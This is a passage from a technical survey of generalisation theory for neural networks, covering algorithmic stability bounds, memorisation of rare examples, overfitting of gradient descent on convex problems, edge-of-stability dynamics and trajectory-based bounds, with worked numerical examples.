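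Taheri and Thrampoulidis give one example without mentioning the tangent kernel: a tanh network trained on linearly separable data, with all hidden weights starting at zero. At zero weights, however, each unit's tangent features are a multiple of the input, so the tangent-kernel method is a linear classifier.

For the XOR problem, the NTK margin is of order $1/d$, so the rate $1/(\gamma^2n)$ becomes $d^2/n$. This requires about $d^2$ examples, whereas Glasgow's network needs only about $d$. For standard Gaussian initialisation, Taheri and Thrampoulidis give an explicit rate of $d^3/n$ at a width of order $d^6$. This rate is worse because the network's initial outputs can be as large as $\sqrt d$ and training has to overcome them.

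Taheri and colleagues do learn XOR from order $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove this by calculating the weights directly instead of using stability. They train a two-layer network of constant width with activation $z^2$, using SGD with a fresh batch at each step and a step size equal to the width. In each hidden unit, the component that carries the XOR signal doubles with every step, from order $1/\sqrt d$ to order $\sqrt d$. Sampling noise grows more slowly, so the signal dominates after about $\log d$ steps. They use stability for their kernel-regime theorems, not for this feature-learning result, and they describe their stability result for noisy labels as "almost in the NTK regime".

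Near-convexity rules out this kind of growth. When a signal grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$ because each step multiplies it, a small difference between two runs along the same direction grows by the same factor. Glasgow's network also relies on such growth, whereas the proofs above keep the total growth below a constant. Growth by $\sqrt d$ does not by itself rule out a stability bound, since the replaced example contributes only order $1/n$ at each step. But a stability proof for feature learning would have to show that the two runs separate quickly only along a few directions and only for a short time, and bounding the curvature everywhere by its worst value does not show this.

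The theorem of Ma and colleagues for homogeneous networks does not limit how far the weights move from their starting values, so it does not confine training to the kernel regime. However, its assumption about the training loss rules out interpolation. Ma and colleagues also show that, for networks with three unnormalised layers, the test loss approaches its lowest possible value if the training loss does so within a moderate number of steps. This result covers training that learns the target without fitting the noise, but it assumes that training learns the target, and its bound does not distinguish a network that learned features from one that did not.

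Ma and colleagues also list stability results for SGD that allow constant step sizes on non-convex losses without a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. These results bound the gradient of the test loss instead of the generalisation gap, and they do not cover repeated passes over the data. When the loss is non-convex, the test loss can be high even where its gradient is small.

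## Objections to stability as an explanation, and the replies

A stability bound can be correct and still fail to explain why trained networks generalise, because it may be just as large for a network that predicts well as for one that predicts no better than chance. In some problems, the most accurate learner is also unstable.

### Uniform stability ignores the labels

Zhang and colleagues objected that uniform stability is a worst case over all datasets, so a procedure that can fit random labels has poor uniform stability even when it is trained on real ones. In their experiments, a small Inception network had a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points on the true labels and 90 on random ones, so the uniform stability parameter of its training procedure, measured in classification error, is at least about 0.9. That is more than six times the gap on the true labels, and no sharper analysis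 can lower it. They called for a weaker notion of stability that takes the data into account, but noted that researchers had found the weakest such notion hard to use.

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, took up this suggestion. They used a form of on-average stability, which depends on the actual data distribution and the starting weights. For convex losses and one pass of SGD with steps $c/\sqrt t$, the gap after $T$ steps is at most of order

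$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,r_0}\;T^{1/4}}{n}+\frac{c\,\sigma\sqrt T}{n},$$

where $r_0$ is the excess risk of the starting weights and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient between examples. The worst-case bound for the same steps is of order $\sqrt T/n$. If the start is already good and the gradients hardly vary, SGD barely moves and is almost perfectly stable.

Their bound for non-convex losses uses steps $c/t$ and is of order

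$$\frac1n\,\bigl(\mathbb E[\text{test loss}]\cdot T\bigr)^{\frac{ch}{1+ch}},$$

leaving out factors that depend on $c$, $h$ and the slope of the loss. The number $h$ replaces the worst-case curvature $\beta$ of Hardt and colleagues, and depends mainly on the curvature and the loss at the starting weights. The labels now enter through the test loss, but only weakly. For $\beta=1$ and 50,000 steps, the theorem requires $c$ to be at most about 0.0005. The exponent is then close to zero, so the bound hardly depends on the test loss, and all the steps together sum to only 0.006. The theorem also covers just one pass over the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues' networks needed several passes before they began to fit random labels.

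In a test on MNIST with a convolutional network of 18,000 weights, the data-dependent bound was about ten times smaller than the uniform one. But Kuzborskij and Lampert computed it with $c=0.001$, and their estimate of $\beta$, 1,692, requires $c$ to be at most 0.0006. The experiment therefore suggests that averaging over the data helps, but it does not give a guarantee for that network.

Richards and Kuzborskij's later theorem is a better reply to the objection, because its bound grows with the distance the weights must move to fit the labels and it holds for many passes over the data.

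### Fitting noise forces instability

The generalisation gap of a network that interpolates noisy labels cannot go to zero as $n$ grows, so neither can its uniform stability parameter. If each binary label has a 5% chance of being flipped, whatever the input, both are at least 5 percentage points for every $n$.

The argument extends to any training error. If an algorithm has on-average stability $\varepsilon$, its expected training error is at least $0.05-\varepsilon$. An algorithm with stability 0.01, for example, misclassifies at least 4% of its training examples on average. This is why Ma and colleagues had to assume that the training loss stays above half the noise level.

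This argument also applies to benign overfitting, because benign overfitting concerns the excess risk, not the generalisation gap. The earlier linear example, with one useful feature and $p$ irrelevant ones, shows the difference. Suppose the noise has variance 1, $p=n^2/10$, and the irrelevant features have a total variance of $n^{2/3}$. The interpolating solution with the smallest weights then behaves as follows.

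| Training examples | Irrelevant features | Training loss | Excess risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^5$ | 0 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | $10^7$ | 0 | 0.003 | 1.003 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{11}$ | 0 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

In benign overfitting, the predictor becomes almost as good as possible while the gap between its training and test error stays at the noise level. With 1,000 examples, redrawing the noise in one training label changes the prediction for that input by about 1.4 and for an unrelated input by about 0.005. On-average stability measures the change at the replaced example, so the gap it gives is correctly large. A proof of benign overfitting must instead show that the fitted noise hardly affects predictions for other inputs.

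The early-stopping theorems avoid the problem because they apply to networks whose training stops before they interpolate the data. In the earlier example with 10,000 noisy examples, a noise level of 0.5 and a training time of 100, the theorem of Richards and Kuzborskij bounds the gap between training and test loss by about 0.005 if all constants are 1. Since the test loss can't be below 0.5, the training loss must still be at least 0.495 when training stops.

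### Rare examples may have to be memorised

Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that, in the settings where interpolation is benign, standard methods that do not interpolate reach the same optimal error. Benign overfitting therefore does not explain why practitioners train networks until they fit all the training data. Feldman (2019) proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that they do so because a learner that does not memorise is less accurate when many kinds of input are rare.

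Feldman defines how strongly an algorithm memorises the label of a training example as

$$\Pr[\text{correct on it, when trained with it}]-\Pr[\text{correct on it, when trained without it}].$$

This value, averaged over the training set and over datasets, equals the expected gap in accuracy, apart from the small difference between training on $n$ and on $n-1$ examples. It is therefore a version of on-average stability that we can compute for each example separately.

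In Feldman's model, the data consist of many distinct types of input, and a learner cannot predict the label of a type that it has never seen. Suppose there are 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and that the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, a pattern known as a Zipf distribution. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. Feldman proves that a learner's test error is at least

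$$\text{the best possible error}+\tau\times\text{(expected number of these single examples it gets wrong)},$$

where $\tau$ is the expected frequency of a type that appears exactly once. Here $\tau$ is about $0.47/n$. The rarest type has a frequency of only $0.09/n$, so memorising it is nearly useless, but nobody can tell from one example whether its type is that rare. With ten equally likely classes, two learners compare roughly as follows.

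| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every example | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| Guesses on every type it has seen only once | 15% | 22% | 7 points |

The second learner is more stable and has half the generalisation gap, but it is less accurate. The argument also justifies fitting some wrong labels, because a learner should fit the label of the only example of its type as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. Fitting a wrong label is unnecessary, and can do harm, when the training set contains many correctly labelled examples of the same type.

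Some evidence comes from differential privacy, which prevents an algorithm from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites experiments by Papernot and co-workers in which models trained privately reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. Private training also adds noise, so being unable to memorise may not account for the whole difference.

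Feldman and Zhang measured memorisation. Retraining a network once without each example would take millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6.

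They also looked for memorised training examples that substantially raise accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 2.9% of the test images, and most of these images had only one influential training example. In most pairs the two images looked alike. The theory predicts this, but the effect is modest, because removing the memorised third of the training data lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than removing a random third. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, which has little variety and many examples per class.

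Work since then has mostly extended the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that Zheng and Jiang confirmed the theory for language tasks. The survey also warns that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model combine what it learned from rare examples.

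A small generalisation gap does not always indicate a good learner. In Feldman's model, on-average stability still measures the gap correctly, but a bound on it cannot show that the learner is nearly optimal. Unlike the instability from noise, the instability in this model fades with more data, because as the training set grows and the number of types stays fixed, fewer examples are the only one of their type.

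### Gradient descent can overfit convex problems

The stability guarantees for convex losses in the earlier sections assume that the loss is smooth. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, showed how much depends on this. They studied convex losses with bounded slope that may have kinks, and proved that in sufficiently many dimensions the excess risk of full-batch gradient descent can be at least of order

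$$\eta\sqrt T+\frac{1}{\eta T}.$$

With the usual choice of $T=n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt n$, the first term is of order 1 however large $n$ is. One pass of SGD with the same step size has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, SGD needs about 10,000 steps on single examples to reach an excess risk of 0.01, while gradient descent needs about $10^8$ steps, each over the full training set. Adding a penalty on large weights does not essentially change this.

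The construction starts from a problem by Bassily and co-workers on which gradient descent is unstable. For almost all examples, the loss is the largest coordinate of the weight vector, or zero if no coordinate is positive. A rare example, with probability $1/n$, has a loss that pushes all coordinates up very slightly. If the training set lacks the rare example, gradient descent starts at zero and never moves. If the set contains it, the first step makes every coordinate slightly positive, and each later step pushes a different coordinate down to about $-\eta$. After $T$ steps, the weights are a distance of $\eta\sqrt T$ from where they would be without the rare example, which is 1 for 10,000 steps of size 0.01.

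This instability alone does not cause overfitting, because gradient descent has a low test loss wherever it ends up. Amir and colleagues therefore combined it with the hidden-coordinate example of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, so that the unstable steps move gradient descent towards weights with zero training loss and a high test loss. The overfitting requires both the instability and the hidden coordinate. SGD is also unstable on the example of Bassily and colleagues, yet it provably generalises.

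One weakness of this result is that its dimension is exponential in $n$. For 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the dimension has about 3,000 digits. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced it to order $n^2$, or about $2\times10^{10}$ in this example. Gradient descent therefore needs at least about $\sqrt d$ examples in $d$ dimensions to reach a non-trivial test error.

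Two later papers extend the problem to longer training and larger samples. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that SGD can generalise optimally after its first pass and begin to overfit in the second. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a learnable problem where, with a sample size proportional to the dimension, the minimiser of the training loss will probably be unique and overfit. It also proves that when gradient descent keeps the weights in a bounded region, its generalisation gap can be of order $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{1.5}}$. For $n=10{,}000$ and a training time $\eta T$ of 10,000, this lower bound is 0.1, while the best upper bound, $\eta T/n$, is 1.

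These results are consistent with the stability theorems for smooth losses. If the curvature never exceeds $2/\eta$, those theorems bound the generalisation gap by order $\eta T/n$ in any dimension, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for the usual step size. The loss of Schliserman and colleagues is differentiable everywhere, but its curvature must exceed $2/\eta$ somewhere, or the gap could not stay large. The constructions are deliberately adversarial, so they do not show that gradient descent overfits on ordinary data, but they rule out a general explanation that uses only convexity and a bounded slope, and the loss of a ReLU network is not even convex.

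### Measured and certified stability

Stability bounds for realistic training runs are often larger than the largest possible loss, only partly because the proofs are loose. Trained networks are also unstable, as Feldman and Zhang's memorisation measurements show. The average memorisation value equals the generalisation gap. If 32% of the ImageNet examples have a value of at least 0.3 and the rest are not negative on average, the average is at least about 0.1, so no valid bound on the gap of those networks can be below about 10 percentage points.

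In October 2026, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* tried to replace general proofs with a computation for one training run. At every training step, the method tracks an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could take if someone replaced up to $k$ of the training examples with anything else. After the last step, it runs a test input through the network with these intervals as weights, which gives an interval for the loss. The width of the loss interval bounds how much replacing up to $k$ examples can change the loss on that input.

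Such a certificate holds for one dataset, whereas the expected gap is an average over datasets. The method therefore considers datasets at every distance $k$ from the observed one and multiplies the certificate at distance $k$ by $e^{-k/\sqrt n}$. It then multiplies the largest of these values by a correction factor, which is about 3.9 at 95% confidence. The result bounds the expected gap even if the loss is not convex or smooth, provided that the intervals stay finite.

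The experiments are small. Most train a classifier with one hidden layer of 16 units on 500 examples for at most 1,000 steps. The inputs are 50 numbers summarising each MNIST image, or fixed features from a pretrained 18-layer residual network or a language model. The longest run is 2,500 steps, on an artificial two-dimensional problem. The bounds are orders of magnitude smaller than other valid stability bounds and close to numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. On the two-dimensional problem, a numerical version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound is consistently too small to be valid.

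The certificates loosen as networks get deeper or train longer, because the intervals at each step also include weights that no training run could produce. The certified networks have one to five hidden layers on frozen features, so the method is still far from certifying a deep network trained from scratch. Stronger gradient clipping also tightens the bounds, so a better certificate can result from easier arithmetic instead of better generalisation.

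### Limits on every bound of this kind

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a limit that better proofs cannot remove. In the overparameterised setting, no bound that uses only the training set and the trained model is uniformly tight, meaning close to the true test loss for every algorithm and every data distribution. If $d$ is the largest number of inputs on which a class of models can produce every possible labelling, and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, then any such estimate of the test error is off by at least about $\tfrac18$ for a large share of algorithms and distributions.

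A stability bound also takes the algorithm into account, which helps to a limited extent. Suppose the target is a parity and the training set is too small to determine which one. An algorithm that favours certain parities returns a favoured one that fits the data. If that parity is the target, the model's error is zero. If the target is a different parity with the same training labels, the algorithm returns the same model, but its error is $\tfrac12$ because two different parities disagree on half of all inputs.

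Any bound computed from the algorithm and the training set has the same value in both cases, although the true error is 0 in one and $\tfrac12$ in the other. The best estimate is therefore $\tfrac14$, which is off by $\tfrac14$ either way. With linear functions over 11 classes, two functions disagree on $\tfrac{10}{11}$ of the inputs, and the unavoidable error in the estimate rises to about 0.45. An algorithm that learns some targets well from few examples therefore cannot have a bound that is tight for all targets. Gastpar and colleagues note that SGD on certain networks provably learns suitable sets of parities.

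The result does not cover bounds that also depend on the data distribution, such as on-average stability bounds. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for particular combinations of algorithm and distribution, which include stability theorems that assume a margin or a nearby solution. A held-out validation set also gives an accurate estimate, but it does little to explain why the algorithm generalises.

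In September 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* went further and asked what could justify such assumptions. In one of its examples, functions have 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. After three observations, $19^{16}$ functions still fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at any unseen input. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely therefore predicts at chance. Past experience does not solve the problem, because predicting what kind of task will come next is itself a learning problem. The paper argues that theory can guarantee against overfitting or against underfitting, but not both.

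The paper itself favours short computer programs that have access to all the available information. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. The paper proves that another method can do better only to the extent that that method's code already contains information about the data. The ideal predictor is not computable, and the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

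This objection applies to every theory of generalisation, and stability theorems are not meant to answer it. They prove that networks trained by gradient descent predict well if the labels have a certain structure. Researchers can test whether a given dataset has that structure, as Arora and colleagues did with the labels of MNIST and CIFAR images, without first justifying a universal preference for simple programs.

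## Two other analyses of the algorithm: step size and training path

Proofs of algorithmic stability compare two training runs. Other analyses study a single run and use either its step size, which rules out some minima, or the gradients along its path.

### The curvature limit

Near a minimum $w^*$, the loss along one direction is approximately $\tfrac12h(w-w^*)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The slope is $h(w-w^*)$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

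$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(1-\eta h)(w_t-w^*).$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1-\eta h$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for positive $h$ means $h<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit on $h$ is 20. The table shows what happens to weights that start 0.001 away from the minimum.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Displacement after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.00003 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.00003 |
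| 20 | −1 | −0.001 |
| 50 | −4 | −1.024 |

Gradient descent therefore leaves the minimum with curvature 50 even if the training loss there is zero. With many weights, the same rule applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, can be at most $2/\eta$ at a stable minimum. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* that this condition is also necessary for stability under SGD. For the heavy-ball method with momentum $\rho$, the limit is $(2+2\rho)/\eta$, which is 38 in the example if $\rho=0.9$.

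Dynamical stability concerns which minima gradient descent can reach and stay at on one dataset, whereas algorithmic stability concerns the effect of changing a training example. The step size $\eta$ affects the two in opposite ways. Algorithmic stability bounds of order $\eta T/n$ get worse as $\eta$ grows, while a larger $\eta$ leaves fewer minima where gradient descent can stay.

### Training at the edge of stability

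Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that full-batch training usually reaches this limit. In one experiment, they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The sharpness rose steadily to $2/\eta=200$, a process they call progressive sharpening. The weights then oscillated along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and the loss spiked after about 215 steps. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit. When they cut the step size from $2/200$ to $2/300$ in another run, the sharpness immediately started to rise again.

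Step sizes small enough to avoid the limit are impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network with steps so small that training was almost continuous, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. Keeping sharpness below the limit, which is 2 divided by the step size, would therefore require a step size under 0.0009. Sharpening is weaker in wider networks and disappears in the infinite-width kernel regime. Under SGD, sharpness does not settle at any fixed value. They do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

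A simple model explains why training does not diverge. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $\theta$ the other weights, and suppose the loss is $L_0(\theta)+\tfrac12h(\theta)x^2$. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ contains the term $\tfrac12x^2\nabla h$, so each step lowers the curvature $h$ by about $\tfrac12\eta x^2\|\nabla h\|^2$. This reduction is negligible while $x$ is tiny. Once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, $x$ grows until the reduction brings $h$ back below $2/\eta$, and then $x$ shrinks and sharpening resumes. Damian and co-workers call this self-stabilisation, and *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) also describes it.

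Rigorous results are still mostly local or for toy problems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function and proved why gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) averages out the oscillations and accurately predicts the long-term training path of small networks, though it may fail for ReLU. *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces the loss spikes. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold $2/\eta$ by comparing consecutive steps, without requiring a nearby minimum. But Lee and Lee point out that earlier explanations presumed progressive sharpening without defining its mechanism.

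### Low curvature means a smoother function

Mulayoff and colleagues connect sharpness to the learned function for two-layer ReLU networks with a single number as input, trained in both layers. Each hidden unit $a\,\sigma(wx-b)$ adds a kink where the slope changes by $|aw|$. A large kink needs large weights, and these make the output's gradient large on every example for which the unit is on. At a minimum that fits every example, the Hessian is the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over the examples, so a large kink that affects many examples forces the sharpness up. Mulayoff and colleagues prove that the sharpness is at least $1+2\int|f''|g$, where the integral adds up the kinks with weights $g$. Since the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$,

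$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

The weight $g(x)$ is the smaller of

$$\Pr(X>x)^2\;\mathbb E[X-x\mid X>x]\;\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X>x]^2}$$

and the same expression for the inputs on the other side, where $X$ is a random training input. For many inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, $g(0)$ is 0.14 and $g(0.9)$ is 0.00017. With $\eta=0.1$, a single kink at 0 can change the slope by at most 68, but one at 0.9 can change it by 55,000. Beyond the outermost examples there is no limit.

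The bound holds for any width and any starting weights. In an experiment, tripling the step size near a minimum made the loss jump, and gradient descent then settled on a smoother function that also fitted the data.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the curvature limit rules out interpolation when labels are noisy. If $n$ inputs are evenly spaced and the noise has size $\sigma$, the slope between neighbouring examples is of order $\sigma n$. The slope changes by that much at about $n$ places, so these changes add up to order $\sigma n^2$, and every interpolating network has sharpness of at least that order. For 10,000 examples and $\sigma=1$, gradient descent could stay at such a minimum only with a step size of order $10^{-8}$ or smaller.

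The convergence theorems avoid this conflict because their networks include the factor $1/\sqrt m$. If both layers train, that factor divides the curvature from the hidden units by $\sqrt m$. The limit on the weighted kinks therefore rises to order $\sqrt m/\eta$, which hardly restricts a very wide network. Qiao and colleagues study networks without this factor.

Their main theorems do not assume that the network fits the training data perfectly. When it doesn't, the limit on the kinks rises by at most $x_{\max}\sqrt{2\times\text{training loss}}$, where $x_{\max}\ge1$ is the largest input size. Functions with a limited total of kinks form a small class, which gives a uniform convergence bound for all networks below the curvature limit. On an interval well inside the range of the data, the bound on the generalisation gap is of order $n^{-2/5}$, whatever the width. For evenly spread inputs,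 the interval can cover the middle two thirds of that range.

Qiao and colleagues also show that if the network fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its squared error is of order $n^{-4/5}$, the best possible rate for targets with a limited total change of slope. No kernel method can guarantee better than $n^{-2/3}$ for the same targets. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the two rates are 0.0006 and 0.002. This guarantee for feature learning depends on the step size, which is known before training. However, they do not prove that gradient descent reaches a network that fits well enough, though it did in their experiments. A step size that is too large also prevents the network from following a target with sharp bends, and in the experiments the error was lowest at an intermediate step size.

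### The guarantee weakens in high dimensions

Ma and Ying (2021) show in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* that, for general inputs, flat minima limit how fast the learned function can change with its input. The first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so the function's sensitivity to its inputs is linked to its sensitivity to those weights. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the theorem of Mulayoff and colleagues to several inputs.

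Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, then studied how much this smoothness helps networks generalise. For inputs spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional ball, they prove that the gap of every two-layer ReLU network below the curvature limit is at most of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and that no guarantee for all such networks can fall faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. For networks that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights, the gap falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension. The table shows how many times more data is needed to halve each rate.

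| Dimension | Proven guarantee | Best any guarantee could do | With a weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 million | 45 | 16 |
| 100 | $6\times10^{60}$ | $2\times10^{15}$ | 16 |

Most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, where a plane can cut off a small cap containing very few examples. A unit that is active only in that cap can have large weights while barely affecting the average curvature, and the number of separate caps grows exponentially with the dimension. The authors call the result neural shattering.

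This also happens in training. With 512 noisy examples of a linear target in 10 dimensions, gradient descent with $\eta=0.9$ produced units that were each active on at most about 10% of the examples. On the training inputs, the network's squared distance from the true function was 1.105, about the noise level of 1, so it had fitted the noise. Training with a small step size and a weight penalty reduced this distance to 0.055.

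*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much the curvature limit helps depends on the shape of the data. If the inputs lie on a few $m$-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the generalisation gap is at most of order $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, which depends on $m$ instead of the full dimension. Even for data on lines, this bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$. If all inputs instead lie on a sphere, a plane can separate any one of them from the rest, so one unit per example is enough to fit any labels. For labels between $-1$ and 1 and 10,000 examples, the resulting network has a sharpness of at most 1.0003, so gradient descent remains stable there at any step size up to 1.999.

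When units have biases, the curvature limit alone does not guarantee generalisation for data on the sphere. A minimum can satisfy the limit, and so be dynamically stable, even though a procedure that returns it for noisy labels cannot be algorithmically stable.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1, a network trained on inputs from a sphere ended at a squared distance of 1.02 from the true function, while one trained on inputs from 20 lines ended at 0.07. With labels from the same true function, gradient descent quickly interpolated the labels of 30,000 Gaussian inputs, but it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps on MNIST images. The theorems cover only two-layer networks.

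### A bound from the gradients along the path

In June 2025, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, derived a bound from the whole training path. Under gradient flow, the loss on any example $z$ changes at a rate set by the inner products of its gradient with those of the training examples. Adding up these changes over a training time $T$ gives

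$$\ell(w_T;z)=\ell(w_0;z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK_T(z,z_i),\qquad K_T(z,z')=\int_0^T\nabla\ell(w_t;z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t;z')\,dt .$$

The final loss is therefore a kernel predictor plus the initial loss, and its kernel $K_T$ includes every change in the network's features. The standard Rademacher bound for kernels multiplies the predictor's norm by the square root of the kernel's total size on the training set. Here the squared norm equals the drop in training loss. The main term of the bound is

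$$\Gamma=2\sqrt{\frac{(\text{drop in training loss})\times G}{n}},$$

where $G$ is the average over training examples of $\int_0^T\|\nabla\ell(w_t;z_i)\|^2dt$. If the training loss drops by 0.7 and $G=36$, then $\Gamma$ is 0.1 for 10,000 examples. Labels that are hard to fit keep the gradients large for longer and so increase $\Gamma$.

The kernel depends on the training set, while the Rademacher argument needs a class of predictors that does not. Chen, Wang and colleagues use algorithmic stability to show that other datasets give similar kernels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

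$$\Gamma+\epsilon+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(4n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For non-convex losses, $\epsilon$ is the smaller of $e^{T/2}/n^{3/4}$ and $\sqrt{T/n}$, up to constants and logarithms. With $n=50{,}000$ examples, it is about 0.004 at $T=5$ and 0.07 at $T=224$. It reaches 1 at $T=50{,}000$, so the bound is vacuous over the training times needed to fit arbitrary labels in the kernel regime. The bound assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has bounded slope and curvature. It also assumes infinitely small steps, so it does not describe training at the edge of stability.

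They computed $\Gamma$ for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, and for an 18-layer residual network trained by SGD on all of CIFAR-10. In both cases $\Gamma$ followed the measured gap well. It also rose with the share of random labels. An older bound based on weight norms was 12,557 for the two-layer network. But $\Gamma$ is only one term of the guarantee. For 4,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.12, and the version for SGD has a remainder of order $T/\sqrt n$.

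The bound allows feature learning, but in general computing $\Gamma$ requires the gradients from a finished run. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate it in advance for special cases. For a fixed kernel, their bound recovers that of Arora and colleagues. For a single-index target with information exponent $k_\star$, under a two-stage training procedure, $\Gamma$ becomes small with more than about $d^{k_\star/2+2}$ examples. They present this as an improvement on the $d^p$ examples that kernel methods need for a target of degree $p$, but it is an improvement only if $p>k_\star/2+2$. For $z^3-3z$ in 100 dimensions, the new requirement is about ten million examples, compared with one million for kernel methods.

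### Following the tangent kernel as it changes

Litman and Guo track the tangent kernel itself. Let $\mathbf e(t)$ be the vector of training errors, predictions minus labels. Under gradient flow on the squared loss,

$$\frac{d\mathbf e}{dt}=-\frac1n\mathbf K(t)\,\mathbf e(t),$$

where $\mathbf K(t)$ is the tangent kernel matrix of the current weights and may change by any amount. The final errors are $\mathbf e(T)=\mathbf P\,\mathbf e(0)$ for some matrix $\mathbf P$ that depends on the path. Litman and Guo define a matrix $\mathbf W$ that records how much loss training has removed in each direction $\mathbf h$ of length 1:

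$$\mathbf h^\top\mathbf W\mathbf h=\frac n2\bigl(1-\|\mathbf P\mathbf h\|^2\bigr).$$

This value is $n/2$ if training has completely removed the error along $\mathbf h$, and 0 if training has not changed it. The directions with zero value form the reservoir, and the rest form the signal channel. Training and test predictions change only through the same weight updates, so errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. For the squared loss, the change in the test predictions is exactly a fixed matrix $\mathbf A$ times the change in the training predictions.

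If the labels are a true function plus noise $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$, the test error splits into a bias and a noise term,

$$\text{test error}=\text{bias}+\frac1n\mathbf G\,\boldsymbol\varepsilon_{\text{signal}},$$

where $\mathbf G$ is the matrix that carries initial training errors into test predictions and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon_{\text{signal}}$ is the part of the noise in the signal channel.

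These identities require the outputs to be twice differentiable in the weights, but they place no condition on width, data or kernel movement, so they cover feature learning. In an experiment with a drifting kernel, the changes in test predictions computed from $\mathbf A$ had a correlation of 0.991 with the true changes and a relative error of 0.165. But $\mathbf A$ is computed from the kernels along the finished path, at the test inputs as well as the training inputs, so it describes a run afterwards and does not bound the test loss beforehand.

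Training never changes errors in the reservoir, so zero training loss also requires the initial errors to lie entirely in the signal channel. In the example with two inputs, both kernel eigenvalues are positive, so the reservoir is empty from the start. Litman and Guo list benign overfitting among the phenomena that the reservoir explains, but under squared loss the reservoir can hold only noise that the network has not fitted. When a network interpolates noisy labels, the effect on its predictions at new inputs depends on how strongly $\mathbf G$ carries the fitted noise to them, and the identities do not limit that.

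They argue that SGD suppresses the noise in the signal channel. With batch size $b$, a genuine signal moves the test predictions by an amount proportional to the training time $T$, while noise moves them by order $T/\sqrt n+\sqrt{\eta T/b}$. For $T=100$, $n=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.1$ and $b=100$, the signal term is 100 and the noise term is about 1.3. The $T/\sqrt n$ term assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradient by only order $1/n$. This assumption is itself a form of algorithmic stability, and they do not prove it for a given network.

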